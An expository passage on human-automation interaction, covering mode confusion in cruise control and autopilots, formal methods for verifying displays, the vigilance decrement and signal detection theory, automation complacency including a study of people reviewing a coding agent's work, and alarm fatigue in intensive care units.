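*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. His exit ramp ran downhill and then up to a curve at a busy intersection. He lifted his foot to let the car slow down, but just below 40 the cruise control resumed, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

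Degani's car gave no indication that the cruise control was on. A simplified example shows why a light indicating that it was on would not have been enough. In this example, the cruise control can be off, armed (switched on with no speed set), active (holding a set speed) or overridden (the driver is using the accelerator to go faster than the set speed). Braking clears the set speed. A HOLD light is lit when the system is active, and an ON light is lit when it is armed or overridden.

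| State | Light | Press switch | Press Set | Brake | Press accelerator | Lift foot and coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Armed | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Armed | ON | Off | Active | Armed | Armed | Armed |
| Active | HOLD | Off | Active | Armed | Overridden | Active |
| Overridden | ON | Off | Active | Armed | Overridden | Active |

A driver going 60 sees the ON light and lifts a foot from the accelerator. If the system is armed, the car keeps slowing down. If the system is overridden, the car slows to the set speed and then holds it. Even a driver who has memorized this table cannot predict which will happen, because the light is the same in both cases.

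Suppose the driver thinks ON means the cruise control is waiting for the Set button. The driver switches it on, sets the speed to 40, accelerates to 60 and later lifts off the accelerator. The system goes from off to armed, active, overridden and then back to active. The driver thinks lifting off changes nothing and the system is still waiting, which is an error state because the system is active. The HOLD light comes on only as the cruise control takes over again.

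A driver who remembered setting the speed would not be misled. Andre and Degani deliberately exclude this possibility because they think people should be able to track a machine from its display without relying on memory. Driving ten miles at 60 mph takes ten minutes, long enough to forget pressing a button.

Showing the stored speed would fix the display in this car. "ON" alone would mean that lifting off the accelerator has no effect, and "ON 40" would mean that the car will settle at 40 when the driver lifts off. But many real cars keep the set speed after braking so that the driver can return to it with a Resume button. In those cars, "ON 40" would also appear after braking, when lifting off has no effect, so the display would be ambiguous again. They need something like "OVERRIDE 40" as well.

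### Merging states

Designers can use Heymann and Degani's procedure to create a display as well as to check an existing one. They start with the full machine and merge states until any further merging would make the display wrong. The simplified car has few enough states to do this by hand.

The designer first decides what the driver needs to know, which here is whether the system is off, standing by or controlling the speed. Armed and overridden both count as standing by, so they start in the same group.

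Next, the designer lists every pair of states and marks each pair whose states are in different groups, because those states must stay separate. The four states make six pairs, and the designer marks five, leaving only the pair of armed and overridden unmarked.

The designer then compares the two remaining states, armed and overridden, one event at a time. From either state, pressing the switch leads to off, pressing Set leads to active, and braking leads to armed. Pressing the accelerator changes neither state, so it doesn't show whether they must be separate. Releasing the accelerator leaves armed unchanged but takes overridden to active. Because the designer has already marked armed and active as separate, armed and overridden must be separate too.

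In a larger machine, each new mark can rule out other pairs, so the designer repeats the comparison until a full pass adds no marks. The two states in any unmarked pair can be merged. There may be several ways to combine these pairs into groups, so the designer looks for the fewest groups that cover every state. Each event must also lead from all the states in one group into a single group. The result is the smallest picture of the machine that is still correct for the chosen task.

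None of the simplified car's states can be merged, but real systems often have states that can. Adaptive cruise control has one state in which it holds a set speed and another in which it keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Each of the driver's buttons and pedals has the same effect in both, so a display can label both states "active" and pass the test.

### Searching for traps

A full analysis requires a complete model of the machine, but designers can also look for features that have caused trouble in other systems. In 1997, Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues published a list of six design features that make mode confusion more likely.

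| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| An entry or indication with more than one interpretation | A window that sets either a rate or an angle of descent |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Altitude restrictions that apply in some descent modes but not in others |
| Indirect mode changes | An autopilot that leaves heading mode after turbulence |
| Limits on the operator's authority | A cruise control that ignores the Set button at low speed |
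| Unintended side effects | A new altitude that also changes the mode, as at Bangalore |
| Lack of feedback | A function such as MCAS that activates without any indication |

Rosenkrans quotes incident reports that illustrate two of these features. In February 2007, the crew of a Boeing 757 began descending in flight level change mode, which does not account for altitude restrictions along the way. The captain noticed at about 9,400 feet, before reaching a point they were required to cross at 10,000 feet or above. In December that year, a 737 flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn. Its flight director changed from heading select to control wheel steering mode, and the aircraft turned past its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course.

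A list like this helps designers spot suspicious features, but not the particular sequence of events that will cause trouble. To find that sequence, they can use *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a model can reach and reports any sequence that breaks a stated rule. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review such methods in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* and explain why they are needed. Failures in these systems are hard to anticipate because they can come from unexpected interactions between the parts, including the person.

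John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used model checking to compare a machine with an operator's mental model, much as Heymann and Degani do. In a 2002 paper, he applied it to a known surprise in the MD-88 airliner's autopilot, in which adjusting the climb during altitude capture cancelled the capture. Rushby wrote one model of the autopilot and another of what a pilot might reasonably expect, and the program found the sequence that makes the two models diverge. This was an easier test than finding a new problem, but it shows that the method can catch a mistake real designers made.

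A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins looked for new problems in flight guidance systems. According to Rosenkrans, the team first connected a model of one such system to a desktop simulation so that engineers and pilots could try it out. It then used model checking and theorem proving on a simplified model of a regional jet's system. In 2003 the researchers reported hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback. The analysis was only partial, and the problems it found are close to those on Leveson's list.

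### Formally correct displays, tested on drivers

A designer can prove a display is correct without knowing whether people will understand it. Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, tested this with 40 drivers in a simulator.

One typical adaptive cruise control has six states: off, armed, cancelled, overridden, speed control and gap control. An older style of display shows both armed and cancelled as "standby". Pressing Resume starts the system if it is cancelled but does nothing if it is armed. A driver who presses the button in the armed state may therefore wrongly expect the car to slow down when another vehicle cuts in.

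Eom and Lee compared a conventional display with two new designs that passed a test similar to the merging procedure. The conventional display had four modes and failed because it included the overridden state under "active". One new design left the car unchanged and showed the overridden state separately, giving five modes. The other changed the car so that switching the system on activated it immediately, which removed the need for an armed state, and pressing either pedal cancelled it. This left three modes: off, cancelled and active.

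Each driver used all three versions. After each of ten events, such as a vehicle cutting in, the experimenter covered the display, paused the simulation and asked which mode the system was in. The experimenter then uncovered the display and asked again.

| Display | Passed the formal test | Correct with the display covered | Correct after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four modes, conventional | No | 83.5% | 91.8% |
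| Five modes | Yes | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| Three modes, simpler machine | Yes | 95.5% | 99.0% |

The five-mode display was formally correct, but it did no better than the conventional one. Thirty-one of the 40 drivers said it confused them, mostly because they mixed up the definitions of the modes. Looking at the display made drivers more likely to mistake the armed mode for the cancelled one. They did so in 5 of 43 answers while the display was covered, and in 11 after they had looked at it. The two modes had similar colours, orange and red. All 40 drivers preferred the three-mode version.

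However, the questions may not have measured the five-mode display's benefit. The display separated the overridden state from the active one because lifting off the accelerator has different effects in each. The experimenter asked drivers to name the current mode, but not to predict what would happen if they lifted off. In an earlier study by the same group, the five-mode display caused less confusion than the older display, which combined the armed and cancelled states, so a correct display seems to help when it removes a flaw that often causes mistakes.

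The three-mode version reduced errors overall, but it barely reduced the more dangerous mistake of thinking that the car is controlling its speed when it is only standing by. With the display covered, drivers made 66 errors using the five-mode version and 18 using the three-mode one. Of the 48 errors that disappeared, 35 were mix-ups among the armed, cancelled and overridden modes. The three-mode version has only one of these, so drivers no longer need to distinguish them, which is a real improvement. Drivers made the more dangerous mistake in 9% of the relevant cases with five modes and 8% with three. After looking at the display, they made it in about 2% of cases with either version.

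With the simpler machine, however, a driver who briefly accelerates to pass a truck has to press a button afterwards to turn the cruise control back on, and has no automatic braking until then. Changing the machine is often the better remedy, but users still have some new things to remember, even if there are fewer in total.

These methods' definition of correctness also leaves out how alike two modes feel. Eom and Lee describe research by Horiguchi and colleagues, who represented each mode of an adaptive cruise control as a list of numbers showing how it responds to each input. They used the distance between two lists to measure how easily people would confuse the modes, and compared the results with an experiment in a driving simulator. A designer could use a measure like this to find two modes that are formally distinct but nearly identical in use.

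### Large machines and unpredictable people

Formal methods work well on a cruise control partly because it has few states. Every additional on-off setting can double the number of states, so a system with 30 settings may have more than a billion. Model checkers can handle very large numbers of states, but analysts still have to simplify a real autopilot, for example by replacing the exact altitude with "below target" and "at target". Simplifying can remove important details. Analysts could not have found the trap at Bangalore, for instance, using a model that left out the 200-foot band around the target altitude.

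People are harder to model than machines. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that a full analysis needs models of the machine, its environment and its user. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it. A model of the user has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to formalize, and researchers disagree about how to define or measure some of them, such as workload and trust.

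The proof that a display is correct therefore holds only for a user who has read the display and whose mental model matches the one in the analysis. Most of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods asked about aborting a takeoff did not have such a model. An analyst can partly address this by also testing common wrong models, as Rushby's method allows, but identifying those models takes interviews and experiments with real users.

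A model checker also shows that a confusing sequence is possible, but not how often it will happen. A designer who finds fifty such sequences and has time to fix ten needs to know which are likely. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add probabilities of human error to the approach. The results can only be as good as those probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a machine that nobody has used yet.

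### What a correct display can hide

The procedure for merging states gives the smallest picture that is correct for a specified task. If the designer leaves something out of the task specification, the proof of correctness will not reveal the omission.

In adaptive cruise control, for example, speed control and gap control can share one label in Eom and Lee's analysis because their test covers only the effects of the driver's own actions. But the system also switches between the two by itself when a vehicle appears ahead or leaves the lane. Such a switch surprised Norman's friend at his highway exit. Eom and Lee's display did include a picture of the current state within the active mode, but a designer who followed only their test could have omitted it.

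The risk is greater with rare failures. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, uses formal models and psychology to examine the aircraft's two fatal crashes. Boeing had designed MCAS to make the 737 MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737. When it does only this, pilots have little need to know whether it is active. But a false sensor reading can make MCAS push the nose down when it shouldn't, and the crew must then recognise what is moving the aircraft before they can choose the right way to stop it. Merging "MCAS active" with "MCAS inactive" could therefore pass as correct only in an analysis that left out sensor failures.

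Designers could respond by including every failure they can think of, but they would still miss some. Each failure they include also adds states to the analysis and perhaps modes to the display, and the five-mode cruise control shows how quickly people lose track of modes.

Vicente and Rasmussen took a different approach, which they called ecological interface design. They wanted to bring the benefits of direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects instead of typing commands, to complex work such as running an industrial plant. An ecological display shows the process and its physical limits, such as how much water is entering and leaving a tank, so that operators can reason about faults the designer did not anticipate. It usually shows more than the smallest correct display would, because the designer does not know in advance which part the operator will need.

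Before the China Airlines 747 upset, a correct display of the autopilot's mode would not have changed, but a gauge showing how much control the autopilot had left would have moved steadily towards zero. The same gauge would have been useful for the fuel leak and would also work for ice on one wing, since it shows the remaining control regardless of what is reducing it. But pilots can fit only a few such gauges into their regular scan.

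Designers can put the remaining detail on pages that pilots call up, as the 787 does with diagrams of its electrical, hydraulic and other systems. This keeps the main display readable, but a pilot has to suspect a problem and know which page to open before the extra information helps.

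## Can people monitor an automated system for hours?

On a long flight with a working autopilot, a pilot may go for hours without any reason to suspect a problem or to open the page that would show one. Someone still has to watch the main display in case something goes wrong, and psychologists have doubted since the 1940s that people can do this well for long.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. One of the remaining tasks is to check that the automation is working well, even though companies install it because it does the job better than a person.

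Operators can't check each of a computer's decisions as it happens, because the computer can weigh more variables than they can, and faster. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how reliable their judgement of the results is.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if it hardly ever changes. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible", and that an automatic audible alarm would have to do it. She also doubted the usual ways of keeping operators alert. Making them log readings, for instance, doesn't work because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

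A better display would not solve the problem either. A screen could show the correct value of each variable next to the actual one, but Bainbridge expected operators not to watch it if the automatic control hardly ever failed. A computer that can work out the correct values can also compare them with the actual ones, so it's odd to give that job to a person.

### Two hours in front of a clock

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from the work of Norman Mackworth. In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and Mackworth reproduced their working conditions in a laboratory. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe his test in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For two hours, an observer watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report when it occasionally jumped two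 steps instead of one.

Detection by Mackworth's observers fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more gradually until the end. This is the *vigilance decrement*, the fall in detection of rare signals as time spent watching increases. A loss of that size matters a great deal on a submarine patrol, but it does not make monitoring "impossible". The curve is also an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues caution that individuals rarely follow it closely.

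*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well the observer was doing. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly. If people can recover in 30 seconds, the decline probably does not come from lasting exhaustion.

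### Hits, false alarms and reluctance

An observer who reports fewer double jumps may have become worse at telling them from single ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before reporting one. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals.

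The theory assumes that every event gives the observer evidence, which varies randomly but is stronger on average for signals. The observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages, so an observer with a higher *c* is more reluctant to report a signal.

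d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose an observer starts a watch with 90% hits and 5% false alarms. The *z* values are 1.28 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.9 and *c* is about 0.2. The table compares this starting point with two ways the hit rate might fall to 75%.

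| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Later, if more reluctant to report | 75% | 2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Later, if looking away a sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

In the second row, sensitivity barely changes, and most of the decline in the hit rate comes from greater reluctance to report a signal. The shift in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate to 78%, whereas it would still be 88% if only sensitivity had changed.

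While watching, the observer in the last row detects signals as well as before and is no more reluctant to report them. But the observer reports nothing while looking away, so hits and false alarms both fall by a sixth, and the formulas then give an apparent loss of sensitivity and an apparent shift of criterion. Researchers who want to detect such lapses have to measure them separately.

### Does sensitivity really fall?

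Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about how a long watch affects observers. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect to observers needing stronger evidence before reporting a signal. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported that observers watching for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand became less sensitive to them.

Raja Parasuraman later found a pattern in the conflicting results. Sensitivity tended to fall only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. A pilot who has to remember the old mode label to recognise a new one makes this kind of comparison, although modes change far more slowly than the events in these experiments. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that did not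 fit Parasuraman's pattern.

Some of those losses may be artefacts of how sensitivity (d′) is calculated. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. An observer who becomes more reluctant to report signals should make fewer false alarms, but the number cannot fall below zero. If a test has 200 non-signals in each half and no false alarms in either, a researcher might enter half a false alarm for each half so that d′ can be calculated. The false-alarm rate is then the same in both halves, so if hits fall from 90% to 75%, d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.5 even if the observer has only become more cautious.

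Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016 and tested it by asking people to look for the names of four-legged creatures in a series of words. For some participants, the other words included creatures without four legs, which attracted more false alarms. When the researchers compared only these words with the real targets, the criterion had shifted during the task but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own experiment. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create a spurious loss of sensitivity but think it is unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never declines.

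Newer experiments vary signal strength, which lets researchers estimate lapses directly, because an attentive person should almost never miss a very strong signal. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people doing a different task, likewise treats lapses and a stricter criterion as the general mechanisms of the decline in detection over time. On balance, recent evidence suggests that people on a long watch can still distinguish signals when they are attending, but mostly become more reluctant to report them or stop attending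 for a while.

### Tired, bored or adjusting?

The most popular explanation for this decline is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. If so, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and several experiments have found this. But *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls this explanation "qualitative and vague" at best, and the theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the resource. Some researchers have suggested that the resource is glucose, though there is little evidence for this.

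Underload theories hold instead that watching a clock is boring, so attention drifts from the task to the observer's own thoughts. In support of this, people report more off-task thinking the longer they monitor, and some do better with a second task. Making the task more varied has also improved performance in experiments. One study found that performance declined under both low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, which would reconcile the two accounts. However, Hemmerich and colleagues report that researchers have not always been able to replicate this result.

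A third group of theories treats the decline as a reasonable adjustment. New observers often expect more signals than they get, and as they learn the true rate, they report fewer. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account. The mathematics shows how large the effect could be. If a person counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

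c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where *p* is the share of events that are signals. With a d′ of 2.9, an observer who expects half of all events to be signals should set *c* at 0 and will catch 93% of them. If signals make up 10% of events, the best *c* is about 0.8 and the observer catches 76%. At 1%, it is about 1.6, and the observer catches only 45%. Nothing is wrong with this person's eyes or stamina.

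This strategy assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is wrong for anyone supervising an aircraft. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1% signal rate goes back to 0. Observers learn from experience how rare signals are, but they seldom learn how bad a miss can be, since most supervisors never miss anything that leads to a disaster.

People may also weigh the task against other things they could be doing. On this *opportunity-cost* view, a person watching a reliable machine gains less and less from each additional minute and stops making the effort, perhaps without deciding to. This view explains the effect of Mackworth's telephone call better than depletion does, because answering a telephone doesn't obviously restore a used-up resource. But Klein and Feltmate are probably right that no single explanation is enough, since a person on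 a night shift can be tired and bored and also know that alarms are rare.

### Is the problem an invention of the laboratory?

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argues in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that the decline is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, rather than a weakness in the observer. Nobody would choose to stare at Mackworth's clock, so when someone else imposes the task, the observer adapts sensibly by paying less attention. Hancock therefore wants designers to take responsibility for the result. On this view, the "lack of vigilance" that army officials complained of in Patriot missile crews, after friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, would be at least partly a fault in the job the crews had been given.

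The best evidence that a decline is not inevitable comes from breast-cancer screening in England. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The experts chose their own pace and breaks.

| Women examined since the last break | Recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
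|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

The share of cancers the experts detected did not change, even after two hours for most of them. They recalled fewer healthy women over time, so their overall accuracy improved. In signal-detection terms, their criterion for reporting a cancer became stricter, but their ability to recognise one did not decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts recalled so many women at the start of each session that a stricter criterion mainly removed recalls based on the weakest suspicions.

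In half of the trial, the two experts assigned to each woman worked through the batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same trend, which suggests that it didn't come from differences between women examined early and late in a session. The trend also appeared in sessions of every length, so it didn't arise just because faster or more decisive experts worked for longer. However, the experts could stop when they felt tired, which people supervising an aircraft usually can't do.

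Earlier studies of people at work had mixed results. The wartime radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 when searching for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes. In Norway, the number of cancers radiologists detected per thousand women fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, and their false alarms fell much more.

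Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that drivers of automated cars do get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic settings, and that researchers have seen similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, link the driving results to underload, since a partly automated car on a motorway gives its driver very little to do.

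The disagreement narrows when one compares what the jobs require. A radiologist has to reach a decision about every image, roughly once a minute, before moving to the next, and baggage screening is similar. A driver or pilot supervising automation has no such decision to make. The car continues whether or not anyone has checked it, and nothing records a missed check. This comparison suggests that long hours with rare signals are less harmful than long hours in which nothing requires a response, though comparing professions is not an experiment. Hancock can then be right that the imposed watch causes the problem, and companies that sell partly automated cars impose much the same watch on their customers.

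### When the automation has been right all along

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had only one task, supervisors of automation usually have other work, which gives them a further reason to look away. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a simple flight simulator, tracking a target by hand and managing fuel. An automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

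For some people, the automation's reliability stayed the same, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this *complacency*. Constant reliability seems to have been enough to produce it, because some people in the constant group had automation that was often wrong.

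In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. If boredom were the reason people missed failures, they should have done worse in this experiment, because the job was duller. It seems more likely that people with several tasks shifted attention away from the one that seemed predictable, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

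*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, reports complacency in both novices and experts and finds that simple practice does not overcome it. The word "complacency" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a fault of character that discipline or experience might correct. Experience may itself be the cause, since every hour with a reliable autopilot gives a pilot more evidence that checking it is a waste of time.

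A recent experiment found something similar in people supervising an AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. The agent's work was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two others, and contained a defect but passed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

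Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also spent about half as long on tasks where they missed the defect as on tasks where they found it. A supervisor who has stopped checking may therefore feel just as confident as one who has checked, and asking people whether they are paying attention will not reveal who has stopped.

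A visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the smaller group contained only six people, and having seen a visible failure at some earlier point made no difference overall, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Still, one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand described the same process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

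After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects participants caught then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain the improvement, since no group went without the results, but it resembles Mackworth's finding that observers sustained their performance better when they learned how well they were doing.

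These tasks took minutes, so the experiment tested the effect of success, not of long hours. People who supervise agents all day may face both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervisors lose the skill and familiarity they would need in the rare cases that matter. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would get the least practice.

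### A display still needs someone to look at it

The flight mode annunciator is always visible, as was the control wheel in the China Airlines 747, but each could inform only a pilot who looked at it. According to Jarvis's model of attention, every uneventful hour gives the pilot less reason to look, so an autopilot that performs well leads pilots to give its display less attention.

The remedy depends on what has declined. If people have become less sensitive to the signal, a designer can make it stronger, for instance by keeping the old mode label visible beside the new one. If they have become more reluctant to report a problem, a clearer label may help less than making it easy to raise a doubt, so that a first officer can mention something that looks odd without worrying about being wrong. If they have stopped looking, nothing on the screen will help until something makes them look again.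 The evidence for lapses suggests that people often stop looking, which is why some designers add devices that check whether a person is paying attention.

Another possibility is to give people more to find. Airport security services insert simulated weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. Doing the same with an autopilot would be harder. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting automation if designers deliberately made it fail more often. Simulated weapons don't have this drawback because they don't suggest that the scanner is unreliable.

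The remaining option is her original answer, an alarm that sounds when something is wrong, so that nobody has to keep watching. She saw two problems with it. First, someone still has to notice if the alarm itself stops working, and an operator who has heard nothing for months has little reason to wonder why. Second, one fault in a large plant can set off many warnings, and she expected "a proliferation of flashing red lights" to confuse people rather than help them.

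## Why can more alerts lead to fewer responses?

Designers often add alerts after finding that people don't read a status display. The problem comes from the total number of alarms, even though adding one for almost any single hazard looks like an easy precaution. People who hear many alarms that need no action may respond to later ones slowly, halfheartedly or not at all. This is called *alarm fatigue*, and much of the evidence about it comes from hospitals.

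### Every device has its own thresholds

The simplest kind of alarm compares one measurement with a fixed limit and sounds when the measurement crosses it. A patient in intensive care may be connected to a heart monitor, a ventilator and several drug pumps, each with its own alarms. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary care unit. Monitors produced 227 of them, and pumps, ventilators and other equipment produced the other 199.

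Alarms that each seem reliable can still be a nuisance together. If a control room has 60 alarms and each goes off falsely once every 30 hours, the operator will hear a false alarm about every half hour.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Engineers usually describe an alarm by its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The person who hears it needs a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of alarms that are true. If *p* is the share of checks in which a fault is present, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

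share of alarms that are true = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a fault is present in 1 check in 1,000 and the alarm catches 99% of faults. In 100,000 checks, there will be 100 faults and 99 true alarms. Any false alarms will come from the other 99,900 checks.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 4,995 | About 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | About 9% |
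| 0.1% | 99 | About 100 | About half |

An engineer could fairly call the alarm in the middle row 99% accurate, yet ten of every eleven warnings it gives are false. Making the equipment more reliable lowers the share of true warnings further. If the fault became ten times rarer, only about 1% of the same alarm's warnings would be true.

A designer can raise the threshold, but the alarm will then miss more faults. A miss usually seems worse than a false alarm, so designers tend to minimize misses and accept the false alarms, as Wiczorek and Meyer note in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*.

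### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes.

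Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds and found that 88.8% were false. That percentage applies only to the alarms they judged, not to all 2.5 million. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the alarms judged, so the percentage depends heavily on that patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

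The false alarm rate varied greatly between kinds of alarm. About 97% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm, were false, compared with 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. A nurse who had learned to distrust the monitor in general would therefore wrongly distrust one of its most urgent alarms.

Many true alarms needed no action either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Guidelines call for treatment only if the rhythm causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 episodes lasted that long.

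Some of the excess alarms came from how staff had configured the monitors. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, and the hospital's default upper limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Staff had also switched on the monitors' pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without it, the monitors could classify a paced heartbeat as an abnormal rhythm. An unnoticed configuration error can therefore cause false alarms, which make people less attentive to the machine.

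### Does the noise harm patients?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their totals cannot show that anyone ignored an emergency. The evidence of harm comes mostly from investigations of individual deaths. In a 2010 case Drew and colleagues describe, a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. The US agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have also attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

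These cases make it likely that alarm fatigue sometimes causes deaths, but they don't show how often. When an alarm goes unanswered in a noisy ward, an investigator cannot know whether the staff would have answered it in a quiet one.

It is also hard to show how alarm fatigue grows with exposure. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how closely it follows the number of alarms. In early 2024, 70 intensive care nurses at a German university hospital completed a questionnaire for *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*. Fatigue scores did not differ significantly between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. However, the sample was small and even the part-time nurses heard many alarms, so more alarms could still cause more fatigue.

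Alarms may also harm the nurses themselves. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. This result rests on few studies, and the correlation doesn't show whether alarms exhaust nurses or burnout makes alarms harder to bear.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine studies of efforts to reduce alarms in intensive care. Measures such as adjusting alarm limits for each patient and training staff were generally associated with fewer alarms and less alarm fatigue, but the studies rarely measured patient outcomes.

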